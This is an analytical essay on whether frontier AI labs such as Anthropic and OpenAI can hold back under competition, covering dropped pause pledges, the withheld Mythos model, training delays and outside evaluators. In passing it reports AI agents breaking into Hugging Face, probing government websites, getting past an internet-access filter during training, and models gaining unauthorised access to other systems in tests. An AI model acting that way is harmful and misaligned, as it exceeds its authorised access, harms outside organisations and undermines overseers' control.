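Jacob Coxon's accusations covered Anthropic too. He left on 8 September 2026, less than three weeks before details of Anthropic's draft prospectus became public, and wrote that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, said the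 posts had shocked her but suspected that some of the alarm was marketing before the two companies' listings.

Leike's complaint about products was clearly aimed at commercial pressure. Coxon's was about speed. A lab might hurry because investors demand it or because its leaders think the world will be safer if they win, and either motive could lead to the same release dates.

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company explained that his call applied to models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected to be possible soon, not to the models available then. This position is consistent, but it exempts the products that were bringing in the revenue.

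### Do markets punish caution?

Anthropic's shares rose on Monday 30 November, the day it announced the delay to its next training run. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7 per cent and the Associated Press at 15.9 per cent, because the two figures describe different times of day. The shares had closed at $91.88 the previous Friday. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) reported them at $98.85 partway through Monday, up 7.6 per cent, and they closed that day at $106.45.

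*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* lists two things besides buying by index funds that could have raised the price that day: reports that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about encryption, and speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations. The index funds' buying may have had less effect than it seems, because MSCI had announced more than a week earlier that the stock would join its indexes, which gave other traders time to buy first. Joining an index also does not always raise a stock's price. SpaceX fell nearly 7 per cent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

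The stock was also volatile. It had fallen as low as $73.85 on 25 November. Prices in Zoller (2026), *NASDAQ-Titel Anthropic-Aktie und S&P 500*, imply that it then rose about 11 per cent on the 27th, the last trading day before the announcement. With swings that large, a rise of 16 per cent is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

The delay was also partly known already, because the prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month. Anyone who objected could have declined to buy at $83. And Anthropic lost no immediate sales, because it was postponing the training of a future model. The price would better test investors' patience if a lab held back a finished model for several months while a rival sold something similar.

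AI stocks fell sharply in September after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman and Musk agreed, Dagens PS reports. Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed, so the shares that fell were those of other companies. Investors may accept a short delay at one lab but still fear a general slowdown, which would also reduce spending on chips and data centres. If so, financial pressure hinders both one lab's restraint and the industry-wide limits that sceptics recommend.

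Before the listing, Anthropic's existing investors said strong demand for its current models would keep slower releases from hurting near-term earnings, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. These investors had an interest in reassuring people who might buy the shares.

### What business customers pay for

A lab can finance caution more easily if customers pay for it, and Amodei says they do. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so Anthropic's commercial success follows from its work on safety. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) says Anthropic has customers in strictly regulated industries and 32 per cent of business use, against 25 per cent for OpenAI and 20 per cent for Google.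 The article gives no source for its figures, and it also credits the models' skill at coding, which could explain the lead on its own.

Customers pay extra for Anthropic's models even though cheaper ones are available. Yeni Şafak reports that on the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, but Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending. The figures don't separate what customers paid for security from what they paid for better code. Stability may also matter to them. During OpenAI's crisis, companies that had built their products entirely on GPT-4 looked for a second supplier, and Anthropic was available.

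Even if businesses clearly pay for reliability and security, those are only part of safety. A bank gains from a model that protects its data and follows instructions. It gains much less from tests of whether the model would help a stranger build a weapon, and it may resent a filter that blocks a legitimate request by mistake. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that Anthropic and OpenAI may rethink some of their guardrails as they face more competition from open Chinese models that will probably answer anything.

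## What happened when labs held back on their own?

Investors and customers give labs many reasons to hurry, but in four cases between 2023 and the end of 2026, a leading lab promised to hold back or did so. If competition prevents any one lab from holding back, we would expect labs to keep such promises only while doing so requires no sacrifice, and no lab to stop for long unless its rivals stop too.

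### The pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework. The framework's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. As GovAI researchers Williams and Freund explain in their commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

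Some Anthropic staff described its Responsible Scaling Policy as binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". It also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The policy's text was less strict, because it always included the escape clause that let Anthropic relax its restrictions in response to a reckless rival. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were "conditional in principle".

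On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of the policy, which dropped the pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time, as quoted by Semafor, that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company was giving up "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is very close to the argument of the sceptics, with whom Anthropic had disagreed more publicly than any other company.

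Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He argued that nobody knows enough to choose binding limits years ahead, and that a company that tries will regret some of them. He also thought the strictest security standards were not yet achievable and that sufficient regulation was unlikely. Anthropic added that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

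Some of Anthropic's promises still apply whatever rivals do. It will keep at least its ASL-3 protections, including filters on dangerous requests, limits on access and security against theft, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover any unreleased models it judges to pose significant extra risks. An outside reviewer will check once a year whether it has followed its main procedures. But protection against theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. The old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if rivals did not match them, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards and commits Anthropic to go further only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

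Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more favorably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and then used the escape clause, they argue, it would have had an incentive to claim that it was adding little risk even if it was adding a lot. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

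Mowshowitz agreed that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the pledge later. But he insisted that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make future agreements between labs and with governments harder. He also promised to say publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

This was the easiest of the four cases to check, since anyone could read the policy and see what had changed. It is also the sceptics' best evidence, because the pledge had never forced a pause and Anthropic withdrew it when it might have started to matter. But the company gave up only a promise about future safeguards and kept the safeguards already in use.

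### Withholding Mythos

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic announced a finished model, Claude Mythos, and said it would not release it to the public. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, general access would have given attackers a supply of unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports that Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix flaws before attackers could find them. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

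In October, Amodei described what Anthropic had lost by holding back, after the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine complaints and accused the company of wanting to reach superintelligence first. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei's examples of restraint included Mythos and a decision to turn away firms controlled from China. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026) that Amodei said Anthropic had trained a Mythos-level model by February, so the public waited about four months for it. He said this delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months.

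Outsiders can confirm only part of this. The nine weeks between the announcement and the release of Fable 5 are on the public record, and the partners could see for themselves what Mythos could do. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's word for the danger, partly because a bluff involving so many large companies would soon have backfired. But for the months before April, outsiders have only Anthropic's own account of when it finished the model.

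The size of the lead is also in doubt. Anthropic's published scores, reproduced in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, put Mythos at 77.8 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The gap was much smaller on problems from the US mathematical olympiad, 97.6 against 95.2. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, the technology writer Ramez Naam converted Mythos's results to Epoch's capability index and found it only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes whether Naam's comparison means much. If Naam is right, Anthropic had a smaller lead to give up than Amodei suggests.

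Anthropic may have had other reasons to restrict the model. According to R&D World, a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision. Days earlier, the company had stopped subscribers from using Claude through some outside tools, and its website had been available only 98.73 per cent of the time over the previous 90 days. A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses less by withholding a large new model. Big Technology asks whether "most dangerous" has become another way of saying "most powerful". Anthropic may still have been sincerely concerned about hacking, but both suspicions make the restriction look like less of a sacrifice.

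Rivals did not immediately offer the public a substitute. Meta released Muse Spark the next day, but it ranked fourth on one index of general ability, behind a model that Anthropic already sold. OpenAI said it also planned to limit a new cybersecurity product to a small group of partners. Unauthorized access was a bigger problem. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos on the first day.

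### OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic restricted Mythos before criminals had used it, but OpenAI paused training only after its systems had done harm. In July 2026, its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, Axios reported, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, a stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

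A second, wider pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI was reacting to something its models had already done. It said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

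On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI had released a model even though some of its expert testers thought it felt "off". This time it listened to its staff and waited. Its safety culture may have improved, but its agents had also broken into another company's systems in the meantime, and outsiders can't tell which explains the change. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that ignores its limits.

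OpenAI couldn't have hidden the July attack, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own. Outsiders have much less evidence about the pauses. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley guesses that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about six weeks that autumn.

The labs kept competing despite the pauses, and OpenAI kept releasing models. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models more widely in mid-October, the month GPT-6.1 Astra had been due. OpenAI lost the chance to launch a stronger model to compete with Gemini 4, but it still had two recent models to sell.

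### Six weeks and fourteen days

When Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, some reports conflated several measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to the release of the company's latest model. In the passage of his essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei instead describes delaying the pretraining of the next model from November to January. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

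Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to this kind of work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company also said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

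Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter of that.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait so small that he can hardly describe it. He assumes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it loses the ability to stop its AI, so waiting 14 days each time would postpone that moment by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors join in. That objection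 would also apply to a 90-day wait, since six of those come to about a year and a half.

Google showed no sign of slowing down. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November. The last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents, according to Google. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. All these releases came before Anthropic announced its delay, so they don't prove that rivals exploit restraint, though they are sometimes cited as proof. Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its prospectus on 26 October, but Google's models must have been finished or nearly so by then. Nobody will be able to tell until 2027 whether Google sped up in response.

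According to Tech Trenches, OpenAI responded to the same worries on the day of Amodei's essay by saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. It asked other labs to make the same commitment, but its statement included no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

### Can anyone check?

Tech Trenches argues that the November delay is impossible to audit because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. Meanwhile it kept selling new products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it restricted Mythos to vetted organisations. The 14-day wait has similar problems, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and hasn't promised to publish a log of how it uses each new model.

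Outsiders would have trouble telling restraint from a missed deadline. One critic on X accused Anthropic of falling six weeks behind schedule and passing it off as a moral decision. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested instead that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. This fits with Anthropic having finished three models between July and October that it had not released. A lab with several finished models can start the next one late and still have something to sell.

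Anthropic never claimed to have stopped selling models. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing". Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes that something changed. Transferring more than 100 people from model-building teams is expensive, and too many employees would know if it hadn't happened. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expects that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. A third, Afterimage, thinks the company would gain too little from a fake pause to risk losing people's trust.

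Anthropic also has outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company, according to Johnson. They could help confirm the delay, but they would need both the date pretraining starts and planning documents from before the decision, showing that Anthropic had intended to start in November and had the chips ready. Mowshowitz doubts that labs are giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the labs want to protect their intellectual property.

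Secrecy can affect rivals' behavior as well as Anthropic's reputation. In the race models, one lab's caution makes its rivals more careful only if they know about it and believe it will last. If managers at Google and OpenAI read the announcement as Tech Trenches does, it gives them no reason to slow down, even if it is entirely true.

### How far competition prevented restraint

| Case | Before or after harm | What the lab gave up | What outsiders could check | What rivals did | Cost |
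|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023–2026 | Before | Nothing, as it never forced a pause | The full text and every change to it | Adopted frameworks and kept building | Some people's trust, once Anthropic withdrew it |
| Mythos, February to June 2026 | Before | About four months of public release | The last nine weeks and the model's abilities | Meta released a weaker model, and OpenAI planned a limited release of its own | Much of a several-month lead, according to Amodei |
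| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | After | Two weeks of some training, later most work with tools on its best models, and an October release | The July attack, but hardly anything about the pauses | Anthropic and Google released new models | Unknown, though it kept selling recent models |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Before, by its own account | At least six weeks of pretraining, some releases, and 14 days' research use of each new model | The disclosure in its prospectus | Google had released four models by 18 November, and OpenAI called for limits | At most about six weeks of lead so far |

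The Mythos case refutes the claim that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. Anthropic kept Mythos off the general market for nine weeks, not counting the months that only Anthropic can vouch for, even though it was the best model available by most published measures. But competition may limit how long a lab can hold back. None of the known delays lasted more than about four months, and Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's current policy comes close to stating this limit, since it makes stronger safeguards depend on a clear lead or on matching action by rivals. Anthropic dropped its old pledge, which could have required a pause of any length.

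OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about its safety culture, because almost any company would stop to investigate after its agents had broken into someone else's systems. Regulators and customers would expect it to, and an incident makes restraint easier to justify to shareholders. The pauses are therefore little guide to what the same managers would do without an incident.

Both recent cases of a lab giving something up before serious harm occurred involve Anthropic. In 2019, OpenAI also held back its language model GPT-2, which a research team led by Amodei had built. These cases suggest that the people in charge make a difference, but there are only three, all involving Amodei, and OpenAI faced far less competition in 2019. Amodei said that no incident had caused the November delay, but Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other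 organisations' systems during tests, so the delay wasn't purely foresight.

Anthropic's written promises were a poor guide to what it did. As Mowshowitz reads him, Karnofsky did not think the company should slow down merely because it couldn't prevent the theft of its weights. Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic slowed down mainly to prevent such a theft, although no rule required it to. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he had more hope of a lab taking a stand in the present than of one promising to take a stand later. On this evidence he was right, which gives some support to the view that culture matters more than written policy. But nobody can rely on Anthropic to slow down again, because it is free to decide differently next time.

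Amodei has since made another conditional promise, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would discover that this belief was wrong. A six-week delay is also not clearly the long and costly pause that would make Mowshowitz admit he was mistaken, especially if Lifland is right that it sets dangerous capabilities back by only a few days. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be a stricter test of its restraint than the original six weeks, because the company would be using up more of its lead while Google's newest models were already on sale.

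## Do other labs copy the safety practices of a leading one?

Anthropic claims that its safety practices change those of its rivals. A delay at Anthropic does little for the world's safety if those rivals carry on as before. Amodei's version of the claim, the "Race to the Top", is that by working carefully, Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. This is a much stronger claim than that its own models are safe, and it depends on other companies copying what Anthropic does.

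### How a practice could spread

Amodei describes recruitment in more detail than any other way safety practices spread between labs. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*, quotes a blunter version of his story about recruits, from a 2024 conference. Amodei says that after five recruits have sent a rival their reasons for joining Anthropic instead, the rival "gets really sick of it", and before long it has "a team that's doing the same thing".

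Rivals may get a distorted picture from these lists. Mowshowitz, who thinks the effects are usually good, points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. Money may also matter more than recruits admit. The average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the price of the November share sale, according to Fore.

Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. A bank that has seen one supplier's safety tests can ask the next supplier for the same. A lab can also show that a practice is commercially practical. A company has a weaker excuse for refusing to let outsiders inspect its training runs once a competitor has let them in and kept its customers. Lawmakers also find it easier to require something that companies already do, and only a legal requirement would affect a lab that doesn't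 care what recruits, customers or journalists think.

### Safety frameworks, from one company to a dozen

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. A few days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. In an earlier brief, GovAI counted 13 organisations in all, so the total presumably depends on what qualifies as a framework.

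In March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that within a few months of Anthropic publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, "the other companies all followed suit" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). That is true of OpenAI, which published its own framework three months later, but Google DeepMind took eight months. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took seventeen, and by then the frameworks they had promised at the Seoul summit were due. Amodei also said that Anthropic sometimes follows the others.

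The early followers copied some of the substance. OpenAI also tied its safeguards to test results, but used its own risk scale. It would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind tied its safeguards to "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards.

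The companies' policies differ more on what happens when a safeguard becomes burdensome. OpenAI added its clause on matching a less careful rival six months after Anthropic had broadened its own. If OpenAI was copying Anthropic's rules, it may have copied this exception too, but both companies faced the same competition and could have developed the clause independently.

Lawmakers then took up the idea. Williams and Freund write that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. To the extent that Anthropic deserves credit for these laws, they are probably the largest effect of its 2023 policy, because they also apply to companies that would never have volunteered. But lawmakers who start from what companies already do may not go much further.

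### Copying on paper only

A company can publish a safety framework without changing how its staff work. Outsiders can easily see whether a policy exists but can hardly tell whether staff would follow it just before an important launch, so a lab faces more pressure to have a policy than to make sure it is a good one.

Mowshowitz sees the same weakness in proposals to make labs publish risk reports. He doesn't know how a law could specify a report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game it too. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Mowshowitz describes this as one submission for the law and another "for real". A company may have respectable reasons to promise a regulator less than it hopes to achieve, but lawmakers can then enforce only the minimum it promised.

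A rival lab can quickly copy the text of Anthropic's safety policies, but it will get much less out of them if its own engineers don't report bad test results. Any willingness Anthropic's engineers have to report such results can't be copied with the text, which limits how far a safety culture can spread.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei offered outside evaluators employee-like access, including a desk, a badge, company computers and direct contact with employees, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The evaluators would publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Infobae called this a serious measure that no other lab had taken, but added that it only lets other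 people check on Anthropic and does not slow it down.

Sam Altman responded in a post the same day, calling the commitment "a great idea" and adding that "we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people as saying that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's employee-like access had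 begun.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed its own agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Amodei's offer with METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

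| | Amodei's offer, September | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Ongoing | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Like that of internal risk teams | Roughly that, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, records and researchers, chosen to fit four agreed questions |
| Company's control over publication | Can remove sensitive information, but not unfavourable findings | No veto on findings, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Can request redactions of confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
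| Use of what employees say | Not specified | Not specified | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The rights Anthropic gave METR come fairly close to what it had offered, at least on paper. But before METR's review of Anthropic's research speed was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, needs permission to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

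OpenAI gave less. Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessors but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and he hopes it is a first step towards doing so. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so he thinks its role looks much like contract work. METR will do the more demanding job of looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

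The practice had not spread much further by then. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, praised Amodei's essay in September, but according to Business Standard each pointed to his own proposal. Musk wanted competitors to review one another's models before release, and Hassabis wanted an industry standards body to test them.

### Research that anyone can use

Researchers at one lab can read another's published papers on interpretability, the study of what is going on inside a model, and use the methods without their management accepting any new obligation. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had kept a team on this research from the start, although it had no commercial value for about four years, and had published all the work.

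By November 2026 OpenAI wanted more research into the insides of its models and had engaged Goodfire to do it. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. But OpenAI didn't learn of the subject from Anthropic. Chris Olah, whom Amodei calls the founder of the field, worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Anthropic can claim that it kept paying for this research when the research earned nothing and the company had less money than Google.

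Labs also lose little by publishing interpretability research, because a paper on how a model represents ideas reveals little about how to build a better product. A lab that found a reliable way to control a very capable model would have a commercial secret as well as a safety method. It might publish the method anyway, but the spread of interpretability research is weak evidence that it would.

### Did Anthropic's example cause the spread?

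When a rival adopts a practice after Anthropic, it may be copying Anthropic or responding to something that affected both companies. The best evidence of copying would be a case in which a rival adopted the practice soon after Anthropic, cited Anthropic's example as the reason, and was under no other pressure to adopt it. None of the cases meets all three conditions.

Altman's promise comes closest to copying. He made it within a day, named Amodei, and used the same phrase, "employee-like access". But he also wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Several people and organisations had argued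 before then that testing only the finished model was not enough.

Government pressure followed, and in the White House accord of late September, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. When OpenAI announced its assessors, it linked them to the accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, didn't mention Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had sued OpenAI that same week over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other alleged incidents. Anthropic's offer probably explains when Altman made his promise and how he worded it. The attack and the political pressure may better explain why OpenAI admitted assessors in November, on terms closer to the accord's than to Amodei's.

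Among the frameworks, OpenAI's first version is the strongest evidence of imitation, because it came out five months before the Seoul promise. Williams and Freund also write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and similar contents are less likely to be a coincidence than similar dates. However, the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped Anthropic develop its approach and was recommending it to other labs. The timing of Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks also fits the Seoul deadline much better than it fits anything Anthropic did.

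Government pressure doesn't rule out influence by Anthropic, though. Officials may have been able to ask 16 companies for a framework partly because a few had already written one. If so, the example and the pressure were both necessary, and dividing the credit between them makes little sense.

### Practices that rivals did not copy

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI and xAI, which replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon, did not copy its refusal to allow two military uses of its model, Claude. Other labs also didn't copy Anthropic's delay of the first Claude model, and OpenAI started a race by releasing ChatGPT. Amodei says Anthropic had held Claude back for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it didn't want to start a race.

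Risk Reports have spread further. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it went ahead with a model. By December, Mowshowitz had seen useful risk reports from OpenAI and sometimes from Google. SB 53 requires companies to report similar information, so the law may have contributed as much as Anthropic's example. It is too early to judge whether other labs will copy the 14-day wait before using new models for research.

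The safety practices that spread were mostly ones a company could adopt without losing customers or delaying a release. This is the main reason some critics refuse to rely on a race to the top. If rivals copy only these practices, the race leaves out the more burdensome precautions that competition discourages most. It may also fail to influence the least careful lab, which matters most for misuse.

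Defenders can reply that not every lab has to copy the leader. If one company tries an expensive precaution and survives, lawmakers can require it of the rest with more confidence that it works. Amodei seems to accept that setting an example is not enough, because when he made his September offer on evaluators, he also called on governments to make other companies match it.

### When the leader retreats

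Weaker standards can spread the same way as stronger ones. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments, particularly those on halting releases. Anthropic had added Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals to compensate, but a rival could drop its own pledge without adding either. Williams and Freund were making a prediction within weeks of the change, but it is plausible because any manager who finds a safety promise inconvenient can now point out that the company best known for safety found its own promise unrealistic.

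In the same revision, however, Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund want other companies to promise the same. If several labs did, they would raise one another's standards whenever one of them found a better safeguard, but the cost condition would exempt them from matching a competitor that had spent much more.

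### Does a careful lab speed up the race?

The more serious charge is that Anthropic makes everyone go faster by competing at the frontier at all. Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that others would go ahead with powerful AI whatever Anthropic did. Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that in doing so Amodei affirmed his commitment to racing and ruled out doing much to stop it. Mowshowitz says he broadly agrees with other critics of the essay, including Oliver Habryka, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project.

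Anthropic's history gives the charge some support. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI had started out claiming it would build AI the right way, and that he and his colleagues left because they thought its leaders weren't taking this seriously. So one company that promised to be careful led to a second, and the two now push each other to release better models. If worried researchers leave Anthropic for the same reason and start another lab, there will be a third such company in the field.

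A rough calculation shows how much copying would make up for this. Suppose four existing labs each run a 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, or about 8 per cent together, and a careful newcomer adds 1 per cent. The newcomer's example has to reduce the other labs' risk by an eighth to bring the total back to 8 per cent. If the extra competition also makes them hurry and raises their risk by a tenth, the reduction has to be about a fifth. Nobody has shown whether frameworks or outside evaluators have reduced the risk at rival labs by anywhere near that much.

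Amodei's defence is that a sizable number of companies and countries can build powerful AI, so what matters is how they build it. He denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The failed attempt to avoid a race in 2022 partly supports him, since the race began without Anthropic's product, but it also shows that one lab's restraint achieved little.

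His case is stronger if Anthropic took the place of another lab. If its investors and researchers would otherwise have gone to a fifth lab as risky as the other four, the total risk in the example would have been 10 per cent without Anthropic and is 9 per cent with it, even if no other lab copies its practices. Some of the money would surely have gone to other AI companies. It is less clear that the founders would have started or joined a less careful competitor, because they left OpenAI together over how to build AI safely.

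## Which safety decisions can no outside rule settle in advance?

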